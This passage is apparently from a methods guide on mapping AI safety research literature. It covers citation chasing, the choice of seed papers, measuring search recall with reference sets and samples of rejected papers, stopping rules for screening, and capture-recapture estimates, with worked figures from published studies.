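1. Find possible seed papers, for example with a rough search, and keep those that prove relevant on reading.
2. Go backward through each seed's reference list. Judge each entry by its title, venue and authors, then by the sentence that cites it, then by its abstract and, if necessary, its full text.
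3. Go forward by listing the papers that cite each seed, using a citation index such as Google Scholar, and screen them in the same way.
4. Repeat both steps with the newly accepted papers.
5. Stop when a round adds no new papers. Then ask the most active authors whether anything is missing, and start again from any paper they supply.

Only accepted papers can be starting points. A safety paper may cite the optimisation algorithm used to train its model, and collecting every paper that cites that algorithm would return a large part of machine learning.

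*On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews* (Mourão, Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed the searches of three software engineering reviews that had combined database searches with citation chasing. The table covers the review on matching improvements in software development to an organisation's strategy.

| Step | Candidates screened | Relevant papers gained | Running total |
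|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 497 | 22 | 22 |
| Chasing, round 1 | 741 | 24 | 46 |
| Round 2 | 558 | 4 | 50 |
| Round 3 | 62 | 1 | 51 |
| Round 4 | 15 | 0 | 51 |

The reviewers screened about 31 candidates for each relevant paper in the first round and about 140 in the second. If they had stopped after one round, they would have found 46 of the 51 papers (90%). In the other two reviews, one round found every paper that the full procedure found.

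The databases contained many of the papers that the search missed. Scopus contained 42 of the 51 papers, but the query found only 7 of them. Citation chasing can recover papers like these without anyone working out which term was missing from the query.

### Searching, chasing, or both

Mourão and colleagues also calculated what each method would have found alone. For citation chasing alone, they chose the starting papers from the first 60 results of a Google Scholar search.

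| Review | Relevant papers | Recall, databases alone | Recall, chasing alone | Recall, Scopus plus chasing | Recall, all databases plus chasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and process improvement | 51 | 43% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| When a software task counts as done | 20 | 80% | 30% | 55% | 100% |
| Ontologies in process assessment | 14 | 79% | 79% | 79% | 100% |

The last column is 100% by definition, because the reviews built their lists of relevant papers by combining the two methods. Nobody counted the papers that both methods missed, so the other figures are probably too high.

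Across the three reviews, the databases found 49 of the 85 papers and citation chasing found 53, but neither method was reliably better. Using both took the most work. For the first review, it required screening 1,873 candidates, compared with 497 for the databases alone and 1,076 for chasing alone.

A later test favours citation chasing more strongly. In *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies*, Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) repeated a published review of how companies and universities collaborate on software engineering research. The original team found 33 publications by running 54 search strings in three sources, chasing citations from five randomly chosen papers and looking through some specific venues. The new team found 43 by running one five-word query in Scopus, keeping 9 of the 40 results as seeds and chasing citations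 from them. Only 20 papers were on both lists.

The new team counted 45 relevant papers after removing publications it considered irrelevant or not peer reviewed. Its own search had found 43 of them (96%) and the original search 22 (49%). The new team decided what was relevant, and it was more inclusive than the original reviewers, who wanted papers mainly about collaboration. The difference in definition doesn't explain the gap, because when the team counted only papers mainly about collaboration, its search had still found 36 and the original search 19. The researchers acknowledge a vested interest in the method.

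### Choosing seed papers

Citation chasing can stop turning up new papers while relevant ones are still missing. In the review about when a software task counts as done, chasing citations from the 7 papers found in Scopus stopped at 11 of the 20 relevant papers. No chain of citations between relevant papers connected the other 9 to those 11. When Mourão and colleagues started from the 16 papers found across all the databases, one round found the remaining 4.

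Wohlin therefore recommends choosing seeds from every community that might have relevant papers, especially communities that don't cite each other. The seeds should also come from different authors, publishers and years, and the search for them should include synonyms. Otherwise the citation search starts with the same gaps as a keyword search.

The seeds' age also matters. Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues took theirs from 2010–2014 and accepted nothing published after 2014, so few eligible papers had cited the seeds yet. They compared several ways of chasing from the same nine papers:

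| Order of chasing | Papers found |
|---|---|
| Both directions from every accepted paper | 43 |
| One backward round, then one forward round, alternating | 40 |
| All backward rounds, then all forward rounds | 38 |
| All forward rounds, then all backward rounds | 23 |
| Backward and forward separately, without combining results | 23 |

The team first followed citations backward to older papers, then forward from those to newer papers that the seeds had no link to. With old seeds, going forward first would probably work better. A team that has the resources to search in both directions every round doesn't need to guess which order is better.

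Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used 11 seeds they considered highly influential in AI safety. Influential papers are convenient seeds because many papers cite them, but that can make the forward step very large. According to Toner and Acharya, more than 6,000 papers had cited *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by early 2022. Following citations forward from that paper alone would return more than twice as many candidates as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's whole database search.

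Their 117 candidates therefore can't include every paper that cites 11 influential papers or is cited by them. Eleven papers with 40 references each would list 440 references, before counting the papers that cite them. The 117 may be what remained after the researchers screened titles, or they may have followed citations in only one direction. They don't report the direction, the number of rounds or how they chose the candidates.

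They also don't say how many of the 117 were among the 383 papers they kept. If they kept papers found through citations at the same rate as the others, about 16 of the 117 made the final set, or 4% of it. If they kept all 117, citations supplied 31%. The true figure is probably between the two, because papers with a citation link to a seed are more likely to be relevant than papers that contain "robust" and "model".

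Following citations from every paper they kept from the databases would have better tested what their query missed. But those hundreds of starting papers, including work on noisy data, reinforcement learning and adversarial attacks, would have produced tens of thousands of candidates, which was a good reason not to do it in 2023. A language model can now screen that many abstracts cheaply.

### What medical reviewers recommend

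In medicine, reviewers have used citation chasing for almost 40 years, usually to supplement database searches. *Citation tracking for systematic literature searching* (Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2023) collected 47 studies of how well it works. Of the 45 that assessed whether it helped, 43 found that it did.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because when a study didn't state a clear conclusion, Hirt and colleagues counted a benefit if citation chasing found even one paper that the other method had missed. They also warn that researchers who gain nothing from chasing are less likely to publish a paper about it.

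The two studies that found no benefit had both searched widely for well-defined treatments. One searched seven databases for trials of treatments for chronic depression, and following citations in both directions added no trials. The other screened almost 22,000 records about changing risky behaviour, then searched four indexes for papers that cited the 40 it had included, and found one more paper to include.

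Citation chasing helped much more with the 2023 review itself, whose subject is hard to capture in a query. Of its 50 reports, 26 came from databases, 14 from backward chasing, 6 from forward chasing, and 4 from web searches and experts. In Greenhalgh and Peacock's review of healthcare organisation, another broad subject, an even larger share of the sources came from following citations. AI safety is closer to these reviews than to the depression trials.

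A group led by the same researchers then asked 27 experts, mostly librarians, information specialists and researchers, to agree on guidance over four rounds of questionnaires. Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, published the result as the TARCiS statement (Terminology, Application, and Reporting of Citation Searching). Its main recommendations are:

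- Seriously consider chasing in both directions when a subject is hard to search for. It is less necessary for an easy subject that a broad search has already covered.
- Use every paper that the database search found and the reviewers accepted as a seed. If there are too many, take a sample and explain how.
- Screen titles and abstracts from a citation index, since a title in a reference list may say too little.
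- Consider combining two citation indexes, because each has gaps.
- Remove duplicates before screening, including papers that the database search has already returned.
- Consider another round if chasing finds new relevant papers.
- Don't rely on chasing alone when the aim is to find everything.
- Report the seeds, the directions, the dates, the indexes and the number of rounds.

The evidence for some of these is thin. Hirt and colleagues say that no study shows how many seeds are enough or which seeds work best, and they want larger studies to replicate any result that rests on only one or two studies. The TARCiS panel is less strict than Wohlin about repeat rounds and lets reviewers weigh the likely gain against the work. Most of the 47 earlier studies had probably stopped after one round.

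The advice against relying on citation chasing alone has more support. When researchers repeated published medical reviews using only citations, they mostly missed papers that the reviews had included. The panel also had little reason to understate the method's value, since many members were invited because they had studied it.

Software engineers have had better results than medical researchers with citation chasing alone, perhaps because medical databases have subject terms such as MeSH, which make searches more effective, and software engineering has no equivalent. AI safety has no subject terms either, so citation chasing should find many papers that keyword searches miss. But safety researchers work in separate communities, so chasing citations from only a few seed papers is risky. Using both keyword searches and citation chasing is safer, and the overlap between their results can also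 help estimate how many papers both missed.

### Shared citations and software

Two teams that solve the same problem in the same year usually can't cite each other. Reviewers can still link their papers if a later paper cites both (co-cited) or if both cite the same earlier paper (co-citing).

These indirect links reach further than ordinary citation chasing but return far more candidates. If a seed paper has 40 references and 300 other papers cite each one, up to 12,000 papers share a reference with the seed. Reviewers can rank the candidates by how many citations they share with the seed and read from the top, but there is no accepted rule for when to stop.

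Hirt and colleagues found only a handful of studies of indirect links. One repeated 14 Cochrane reviews and suggested that papers co-cited with the seeds covered the relevant literature better than papers directly linked to the seeds or papers that shared references with them. All the studies tested indirect links as a replacement for database searches, so how much they would add to a database search is unknown. The TARCiS statement lists this question as a research priority.

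*Citationchaser* (2022) introduced a free tool that takes a list of papers and returns the works they cite and the works that cite them. This makes it practical to start from a large set of seeds, though someone still has to screen the results. According to Haddaway's notes on the package, it uses Lens.org, a database that combines academic records from PubMed, CrossRef and other sources.

### Choosing whole clusters

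Toner and Acharya used citations on a much larger scale. They used keywords to pick whole clusters from CSET's map, rather than following links from individual papers, and then cut the list by hand, as described earlier.

Only 5% of a cluster's papers had to contain a keyword, so 950 papers in a cluster of 1,000 could contain none. The researchers removed irrelevant clusters, such as those on spelling correction or health records, by reading the titles of the most cited papers, the papers with the most links to others in the cluster, and any reviews. They then drew random samples from the remaining clusters, large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within about 10 percentage points.

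The clusters also seem to reach across languages. Toner and Acharya repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional clusters. They inferred that Chinese researchers either published on these subjects in English or cited enough English-language work to be in the same clusters. The check was informal and would have missed a small group of Chinese papers spread across many clusters.

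Unlike ordinary citation chasing, their method can find papers many citations away from any known paper, but it accepts or rejects whole clusters rather than individual papers. The five clusters they rejected after sampling contained about 530 relevant papers, judging by their estimates. The cluster that included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contained about 520 more, but they left it out because fewer than half its papers were about AI.

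The bigger loss may be in the clusters that were not chosen. Toner and Acharya say that many relevant papers are probably spread across them, such as reward learning research in a cluster mainly about ordinary deep reinforcement learning. If just 0.5% of the roughly 1.9 million papers in CSET's other AI clusters were relevant, they would add about 9,400 papers to the roughly 12,500 relevant ones in the eight chosen clusters, and recall would be 57%.

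Such losses would also be uneven. One cluster consisted almost entirely of work on adversarial examples, but a subject whose researchers mainly cite ordinary machine learning may have no cluster of its own, and the map could miss it entirely.

Cluster maps are also hard to reproduce. CSET updated its map before Toner and Acharya published, and the update removed their original clusters, so they listed the closest matches in the new version. Their paper also gives two estimates of how much of one 1,352-paper cluster is relevant, 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix, a difference of about 340 papers.

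### Where citations run out

All of these methods depend on researchers citing each other and on an index recording those citations. In AI safety, one or the other fails in several places.

The most serious problem arises when groups of researchers seldom cite each other, because citation chasing can reach its normal stopping point with a whole community missing. Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within either safety or ethics, which suggests that this could happen, although people also cite researchers they never work with. Seed papers from an alignment workshop, for example, may never lead to a robotics group working on safe exploration. Chasing can also favour prolific groups, since authors tend to cite their own papers.

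New papers are hard to find through other papers' reference lists because few papers have cited them yet. Looking up which papers cite older work can find them, but only after an index has added them and their reference lists. This matters a lot in AI safety because the field is growing fast and many of its papers are new.

Forum posts and company reports often have no record in a citation index. Reviewers who check reference lists by hand may find posts that papers cite, which is a good reason not to rely entirely on software. But an index is unlikely to show which posts cite a given paper or each other. A citation chase that starts from conference papers could therefore miss a discussion that takes place entirely on the Alignment Forum, unless someone follows the links on the site itself.

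The indexes also differ in what they cover. Among the studies Hirt and colleagues collected, those that used several indexes found papers in each that the others lacked. Google Scholar took much more time to use than Scopus or Web of Science. If an index covers one community's conferences poorly, chasing citations in it will find fewer of that community's papers, and further rounds in the same index won't fix this.

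## Measuring recall with reference sets and random samples

A team that has combined keyword searches with citation chasing still doesn't know what share of the relevant papers it found. It can estimate that share by checking how many papers already known to be relevant its search finds, or by reading a random sample of the papers the search rejected.

### Testing a search on known papers

A reference set is a collection of relevant papers gathered without using the query under test. If the query finds 45 papers from a reference set of 60, its estimated recall is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%.

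Sixty papers are only a sample, so the estimate has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n papers, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the range is 63% to 84%. Finding 180 of 240 would narrow it to 69% to 80%. The formula assumes that the reference papers are a random sample of all relevant papers, which they almost never are. A large but lopsided reference set gives a narrow range around the wrong number.

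For that reason Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, advise reviewers to collect the reference set before they write the query, and to draw it from varied sources such as earlier reviews, personal collections and citation links. Few reviewers seem to do this. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from many disciplines and 100 plans for Cochrane reviews, all from 2022, and found that only one in each group mentioned testing a search against known papers.

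They also tell reviewers to leave out reference papers that the database doesn't hold. That is the right way to test a query, but a map's readers also need to know the map's recall. Suppose there are 80 reference papers, the database holds 60 of them, and the query finds 45. The query's recall is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%, but the map's recall is at most 45 ÷ 80 = 56%.

Collecting a reference set by hand is slow, so in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* (2006), Sampson, Zhang and colleagues proposed using papers that other people's searches had already found. They measured relative recall, which is the number of relevant papers one search finds divided by the number that all the searches find together. They pooled the 2,014 trials included in 105 Cochrane reviews, of which MEDLINE held 1,456. Three versions of Cochrane's block of search terms for randomised trials found 91%, 94% and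 98% of the trials in MEDLINE, or between 66% and 71% of all 2,014.

Even the figures for MEDLINE are probably too high. Sampson and colleagues included only reviews that had used the Cochrane block, so some trials were in the reference set because the block had found them. They also warn that relative recall can be high when true recall is close to zero. Suppose a field has 1,000 relevant papers, and several searches built around the phrase "AI safety" together find 100. A search that finds 90 of those has a relative recall of 90% but a true recall of 9%.

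### Reading whole conferences by hand

Zhang, Babar and Tell (2011), in *Identifying relevant studies in software engineering*, suggested a reference set that doesn't depend on anyone's search terms. They call it a quasi-gold standard. A gold standard would contain every relevant paper, whereas theirs contains every relevant paper from a few chosen journals and conferences over a set period. The procedure is:

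1. Choose the venues to read and the databases to search.
2. Go through every paper the venues published in the period and keep the relevant ones.
3. Write a query, either from expert knowledge or from the words that occur most often in those papers.
4. Run the query on the databases.
5. Calculate the share of the hand-picked papers that it finds. If this is below a threshold of 70–80%, revise the query and run it again.

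They tried the procedure on the subjects of two published reviews.

| | Systematic reviews in software engineering | Software development across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reference papers | 20 | 52 |
| Found by the first query | 13 (65%) | 21 (40%) |
| Found by the revised query | 17 (85%) | 38 (73%) |
| Results returned, first and revised | 253 and 657 | 387 and 2,404 |
| Relevant papers among them, first and revised | 28 and 34 | 59 and 150 |

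The reference papers showed what was wrong with the queries. Many early systematic reviews were labeled something else, such as "survey". The first query on international development, taken from the published review, included the phrase "global software engineering", which appeared in none of the 52 reference papers.

That second test also offers a rough check on the method. Measured against the 52 papers, the first query's recall was 40%. By the end, Zhang and colleagues had 164 relevant papers from all sources, and the first query had found 59 of them, or 36%. The estimates are not independent, but reading 11 venues gave a fair idea of how the query did elsewhere.

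The scores of the revised queries are less reliable because the researchers improved the queries by studying the reference papers and then scored them on the same papers, as Dickersin and colleagues had done with eye trials. Using half the set to improve the query and the other half to test it would be better, but it requires a larger set. Even without this reuse, a score of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a recall from 64% to 95%.

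Taking the reference set from an existing review is quicker, but the set can turn out very small. *How Good Are My Search Strings?* (Tran, Börstler and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of research on the quality of software tests that took its reference papers from a broader review of software testing. Its three searches found 61.5%, 76.9% and 92.3% of the set, which, given the reported precision, correspond to 8, 10 and 12 of 13 papers. With so few papers, even finding 12 of 13 doesn't rule out a true recall of 67%. Tran and colleagues add that a large reference set also has to be varied enough to represent the subject.

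The easiest set to read by hand would be the papers from a safety workshop, but they would share the field's vocabulary, so almost any query would appear to have high recall. The papers from one year of a general conference would be a harder test. Silva and Oduro's corpus has 3,330 papers from ICML in 2025. If 6.4% of them are about safety, which was the average across the ten conferences that year, reading them all would produce about 210 relevant papers. The reading would take one person several weeks, but every later map could use the result. The readers would need to record which definitions of safety each paper meets, so that teams with broad and narrow definitions could both use the set.

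### Recall for each topic

An overall recall figure can hide large differences between topics. Suppose 40 of the 60 reference papers in the opening example are about adversarial examples and 20 are about control. The query finds 36 of the 40 (90%) and 9 of the 20 (45%). Its overall recall is 75% only if the field has the same two-to-one mix as the reference set. If the field were evenly split, recall would be 67.5%.

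The difference also distorts the map. With 500 papers on each topic, the query would find 450 on adversarial examples and 225 on control, making adversarial examples look like twice as large a topic. Dividing each count by its own recall corrects this, since 225 ÷ 0.45 = 500. But the recall for control is based on only 9 out of 20 papers and has a range of 26% to 66%, so the corrected count could be from about 340 to 870. A topic that matters to the map's conclusions needs several dozen reference papers of its own.

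Differences of this size occur in practice. *Electronic search strategies to identify reports of cluster randomized trials in MEDLINE* tested queries for trials that assign whole groups, such as villages or clinics, to a treatment. The most precise query found 80.7% of 363 trials taken from earlier reviews. It found 33 of the 36 trials from a review of three leading medical journals, but only 33 of the 51 from a review of trials in sub-Saharan Africa. A map of trial locations based on this query would have undercounted trials in Africa, and nobody could have detected this from the overall figure alone.

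### The one published test for AI safety

In Roytburg and Miller's keyword test, recall was 90.67% for safety papers and 80% for ethics papers. With 75 papers of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals are 82% to 95% and 70% to 87%. The overlap mentioned earlier between the sources of the test papers and the sources of the keywords is a bigger problem than this sampling error.

The false-positive rates are also inconsistent with the real search. In the test, the safety keywords wrongly matched 41.3% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics keywords 56%. At that rate, the safety list alone would have let through about 42,000 of the 102,329 conference papers, but in the real search both lists together let through 11,831, or under 12%. The test may have counted papers from the other field as false positives, but that can't explain much of the gap, because only 17% of the papers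 with a safety keyword in the finished map also have an ethics keyword.

The test therefore seems to have matched keywords more loosely than the real search did, perhaps by searching more text. If so, the real search had lower recall than the test, even for papers from those surveys.

The later map by Silva and Oduro gives a rough idea of how much lower. Neither team made the following calculation, which relies on several approximations.

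1. The comparison of the two maps' titles implied that Roytburg and Miller's map contains about 855 papers that Silva and Oduro's first pass would class as safety. This figure allows for the 21% of titles without a match.
2. Silva and Oduro's second pass confirmed 900 safety papers from 2020–2024. About 69% of safety papers survived that pass over the whole period, so the first pass must have classed roughly 900 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1,300 papers from those years as safety.
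3. The earlier map therefore contains at most about 855 ÷ 1,300 = 66% of them.

This recall figure is an upper bound because the 855 papers include some from 2025 and the 1,300 do not. Roytburg and Miller also covered the 2025 meetings of ICLR, AAAI, ACL and NAACL, which account for about 9,300 papers in the later corpus. At the average rate for 2025, the first pass would have classed about 860 of these as safety papers. Adding them raises the total to 2,160 and lowers recall to 40%.

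Different definitions and rules explain part of the gap. Silva and Oduro deliberately kept doubtful papers in their first pass, whereas Roytburg and Miller told their model to exclude papers about a dataset unless they made a new contribution to safety or ethics. The 855 papers in both maps may therefore be the clearest cases. If all of them would have survived the second pass, they should be compared only with confirmed papers, about 900 from 2020–2024 and 590 from the four 2025 conferences. Recall would then be 57%.

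The keywords and the language model together have a recall of 40% to 57%, still far below the 91% for the keywords alone. The combined recall could be lower, because some of the unmatched titles may be workshop papers, which the later corpus leaves out.

Anyone could replace this estimate with a proper measurement once Silva and Oduro release their labels, which they plan to do. They ran a model on every abstract, so their 2,182 confirmed safety papers don't depend on any keyword list. Running Roytburg and Miller's keywords on those abstracts would measure recall for each large topic, but not for topics as small as control, which has only two papers in the set.

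### Reading a sample of the rejected papers

A random sample of the papers that a search rejected can reveal kinds of relevant paper that nobody thought to put in a reference set. Suppose a search finds 900 relevant papers and rejects 50,000 others. If 4 of 500 randomly chosen rejected papers are relevant (0.8%), we can estimate that the search missed 400 relevant papers and that its recall was about 900 ÷ 1,300 = 69%.

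By chance, the sample could easily have contained two or eight relevant papers instead of four. The 95% interval for the number of missed papers runs from about 110 to 1,020, which puts recall between 47% (900 ÷ 1,920) and 89% (900 ÷ 1,010). A sample of 2,000 with 16 relevant papers would narrow this to between 58% and 80%.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) point out in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that recall depends on how many papers the search rejected as well as on the share of those papers that are relevant. Even if that share is as low as 0.8%, recall can be poor when the search rejected many papers.

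| Rejected papers | Relevant papers missed, at 0.8% | Recall if the search found 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 400 | 69% |
| 500,000 | 4,000 | 18% |

A search may have missed relevant papers even if a random sample of the papers it rejected contains none. As a rule of thumb, if none of n sampled papers is relevant, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n. If a sample of 500 from 50,000 rejected papers contains no relevant ones, up to 0.6% of the 50,000, or 300 papers, could still be relevant.

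Silva and Oduro could start by having a person read all 200 of the dropped papers they gave to Gemma, since a person has read only those on which the models disagreed. But 100 of the 200 came from the reliability class and 100 from general machine learning, which is probably a much larger class. If 50,000 of the dropped papers were general machine learning and a person found nothing relevant in the 100 sampled, that class could still contain 1,500 missed papers.

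Mistakes by the reader matter more here than in other checks. A reader who wrongly accepts 1 in 100 irrelevant papers would accept about 5 in a sample of 500 even if the search had missed nothing, and the calculation would scale those up to an estimate of 500 missing papers. ETO's trained readers disagreed a quarter of the time on this subject, so a second person should check at least every paper the first one accepts.

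A team can also use a language model to pick out the rejected papers most likely to be relevant and sample those more heavily. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 50,000, and 70 of a sample of 200 flagged papers prove relevant. That implies about 350 missed papers, and the readers have learned a lot about what the query lacks. But if they also read 300 of the other 49,000 and find no relevant papers, that group could still contain 490. Blair and Maron's 20% was an upper estimate for the same reason.

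Unlike a sample of rejected papers, however large, a reference set can reveal papers that were never in the corpus, provided that its makers looked outside the database.

### Deciding when to stop reading

Researchers have studied this kind of sampling most closely for technology-assisted review, in which software learns from each of a reader's decisions and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first. Readers find most of the relevant papers early, but they have to decide when to stop, and any stopping rule implies a judgement about recall.

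One common rule is to estimate the total number of relevant papers from a small random sample at the start and to stop after finding that many. *When to stop reviewing* gives an example in which 5 of 100 papers sampled from a collection of 10,000 are relevant, which suggests a total of 500. The paper calls such estimates inherently imprecise, and the 95% interval here runs from about 160 to 1,130. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls the rule "seriously flawed". If the estimate is too low, the estimated recall can exceed 100%, and if it is too high, readers may go through the whole collection without reaching the target.

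Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated how often this happens. In a collection of 20,000 papers with 500 relevant ones, readers who start with a sample of 1,000 and aim for 95% recall stop too early 48% of the time. They have to read everything 29% of the time, and the rule works as intended in the remaining 23%.

Their alternative is to sample at the end:

1. Readers work through the ranked queue until relevant papers become scarce.
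2. They then read papers drawn at random from those that remain.
3. They calculate the smallest number of relevant papers that could have remained in the queue if recall were below the target. Before the sample has turned up any, this is found ÷ target − found + 1, rounded down.
4. They work out the chance that a sample would contain as few relevant papers as theirs did if that many remained. If the chance is below 5%, they stop. Otherwise they keep reading.

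The amount of reading needed to confirm recall depends heavily on how many relevant papers there are. In one computer science collection, readers had found 45 of 47 relevant papers, with 5,029 papers left unread. To show that recall had reached 95%, they had to rule out 3 or more relevant papers among those left, which would take a random sample of about 3,200 papers with no relevant ones. In a medical collection with 240 relevant papers, readers had to rule out 13 or more among the 3,369 left, which would take a sample of about 690.

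Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated several rules on 21 collections from finished reviews, 100 times each, with a target of 95% recall. They also tried a version of their test that treats the last papers in the ranked queue as if they were a random sample.

| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 50 irrelevant papers in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Stop at a total estimated from a starting sample | 40% | Most often none |
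| Test on a random sample at the end | 3.3% | 15% |
| Test on the ranked queue | 0.95% | 17% |

The tests save much less reading than stopping after 50 irrelevant papers, but that rule saves reading partly by missing papers. Readers who repeat a test after every paper have more chances to pass it by luck. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen didn't correct for this, although the simulations suggest that it matters little in practice.

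The main objection to sampling is its cost. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes rules based on random samples as the best choice for a statistical guarantee, which some legal cases need, but too expensive in many other settings. Researchers still have no agreed rule for when to stop screening, according to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews*. Newer proposals include estimating the total number of relevant papers from how often the same papers turn up repeatedly, as in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024).

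*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded papers that nobody read, and 57 of them did not report their stopping rule.

The makers of an AI safety map can use the same test without a ranked queue, because it works on any set of rejected papers. For the search that found 900 relevant papers and rejected 50,000, they could show 95% recall by checking a random sample of about 3,000 rejected papers and finding none relevant. To show 80% recall, they would need a sample of about 660.

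## Estimating the total from the overlap of searches: capture-recapture

A random sample of rejected papers takes a long time to read because nearly all of them are irrelevant. Capture-recapture avoids most of that reading by estimating how many relevant papers exist from the overlap between two or more searches. The less two separate searches of the same field overlap, the more papers both have probably missed.

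### From marked fish to papers

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to C. G. J. Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to F. C. Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. Suppose a biologist catches 300 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. After the fish have mixed, the biologist catches 200 and finds marks on 127. If this second catch is a fair sample of the lake, marked fish make up the same share of the catch as of the lake:

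127 ÷ 200 = 300 ÷ N

N = 300 × 200 ÷ 127 ≈ 472

For a literature map, search A does the marking and search B is the second catch:

N = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If A finds 300 relevant papers, B finds 200 and 127 are in both, together they have found 300 + 200 − 127 = 373 papers. The formula implies a total of about 472, so they have missed about 99 and their combined recall is 373 ÷ 472, or about 79%.

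In effect, the formula uses each search to estimate the other's recall. A found 127 of B's 200 papers, so its recall is about 64%, and B found 127 of A's 300, so its recall is about 42%. If the two searches miss papers independently, both miss 36% × 58%, or about 21%, of the papers.

When the searches share no papers, the formula divides by zero. With only a few shared papers, it tends to give a wrong total. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

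N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1

Here that gives 301 × 201 ÷ 128 − 1, which is still about 472. The usual formula for the variance of this estimate is

variance = (A + 1)(B + 1)(A − both)(B − both) ÷ ((both + 1)² × (both + 2))

The variance is about 362, so the standard deviation is 19. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, from 434 to 509 papers, which puts recall between 73% and 86%.

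Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is often too low. For two searches that each look for every paper, they recommend

papers missed by both = (found only by A + 1) × (found only by B + 1) ÷ found by both

In the example, this gives 101 missed papers, compared with Chapman's 99. The difference matters more when the overlap is small. For two lists of 323 and 101 people with only 3 in common, Chapman's formula gives a total of 8,261 with a standard deviation of 3,599. Webster and Kemp's gives 11,014 with a standard deviation of 7,638, so three shared names are too few for a precise estimate.

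### What the formula assumes

Both searches have to draw on the same fixed population. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, wanted to use the reference lists of published reviews to estimate the number of papers on detecting communities in networks. They rejected most of the available reviews because the field had grown too much between their publication dates. One from 2004 had 44 references and one from 2010 had 457.

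The searches also need to use the same definition of a relevant paper, so the formula can't simply be applied to two existing maps of AI safety. Silva and Oduro's first pass classed 3,172 conference papers as safety, and their corpus contained 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. About 514 papers were in both groups. The formula would give a total of 11,600 safety papers, or 17% of the whole corpus. But the overlap is small mainly because the two maps define safety differently, so this total isn't a useful estimate.

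The estimate depends on matching duplicates correctly. If the makers of the map fail to recognise 20 of the 127 shared papers, the estimated total rises from 472 to 561. If they wrongly match 20 pairs of different papers, it falls to 408. Irrelevant papers also distort the estimate, because two searches seldom return the same ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which tests the method on links within a computer-checked proof, shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ the other list's precision. At 80% precision, the total would be 25% too high.

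The searches must be independent, meaning that A finding a paper doesn't change the chance that B finds it. At least one of the searches should also be equally likely to find every relevant paper. If B is a random sample of the relevant papers, the share of B's papers that A found is a fair estimate of A's recall, even if A favors some kinds of papers over others.

### The same result from a field of 800 papers

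Suppose the field in the example actually has 800 papers. Half use standard safety vocabulary, and A has a 70% chance of finding each of these, while B has a 45% chance. The other half use different words, and each search finds only 5% of them.

| | Papers | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vocabulary | 400 | 280 | 180 | 126 | 66 |
| Other vocabulary | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 361 |
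| Total | 800 | 300 | 200 | 127 | 427 |

The makers of the map have the same counts as before (300, 200 and 127), so they would still estimate a recall of 79%, but the true figure is 373 ÷ 800, or 47%. The true total of 800 is far outside the interval of 434 to 509. In a larger field with the same proportions, the interval would be narrower relative to the total but still around the wrong number.

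The error comes from source dependence, which means that papers found by one search are more likely, or less likely, to be found by another. Here the dependence is positive. B found 42% of the papers that A found, but only 15% of those A missed. Independent searches would have shared 300 × 200 ÷ 800 = 75 papers. These searches shared 127 because both tended to find the same kind of paper, and the extra overlap lowers the formula's estimate of the field's size.

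The two searches are independent within each half of the field, so separate estimates would be correct: 280 × 180 ÷ 126 = 400 for the first and 20 × 20 ÷ 1 = 400 for the second. But the estimate for papers with other vocabulary depends on a single shared paper. About 37% of the time, the searches would share none of those papers, and the formula would give no answer because it would divide by zero. If they shared two, it would give 200. The map's makers would also have to know how to divide the field. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), on estimating deaths in the Gaza conflict from incomplete lists, reviews models that let the chance of capture depend on recorded characteristics, which for papers could be topic, venue or year. These models help only if those characteristics account for the differences in how easy papers are to find.

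The size of the error depends on the odds ratio, which is the odds that B finds a paper A found, divided by the odds that B finds a paper A missed. An odds ratio of 1 means that the searches are independent. For any two searches,

papers missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B ÷ found by both)

The table applies this to the 173 papers found only by A, the 73 found only by B and the 127 found by both.

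| Odds ratio | Missed papers | Total | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 423 | 88% |
| 1 | 99 | 472 | 79% |
| 2 | 199 | 572 | 65% |
| 4.3 (the 800-paper field) | 427 | 800 | 47% |
| 10 | 994 | 1,367 | 27% |

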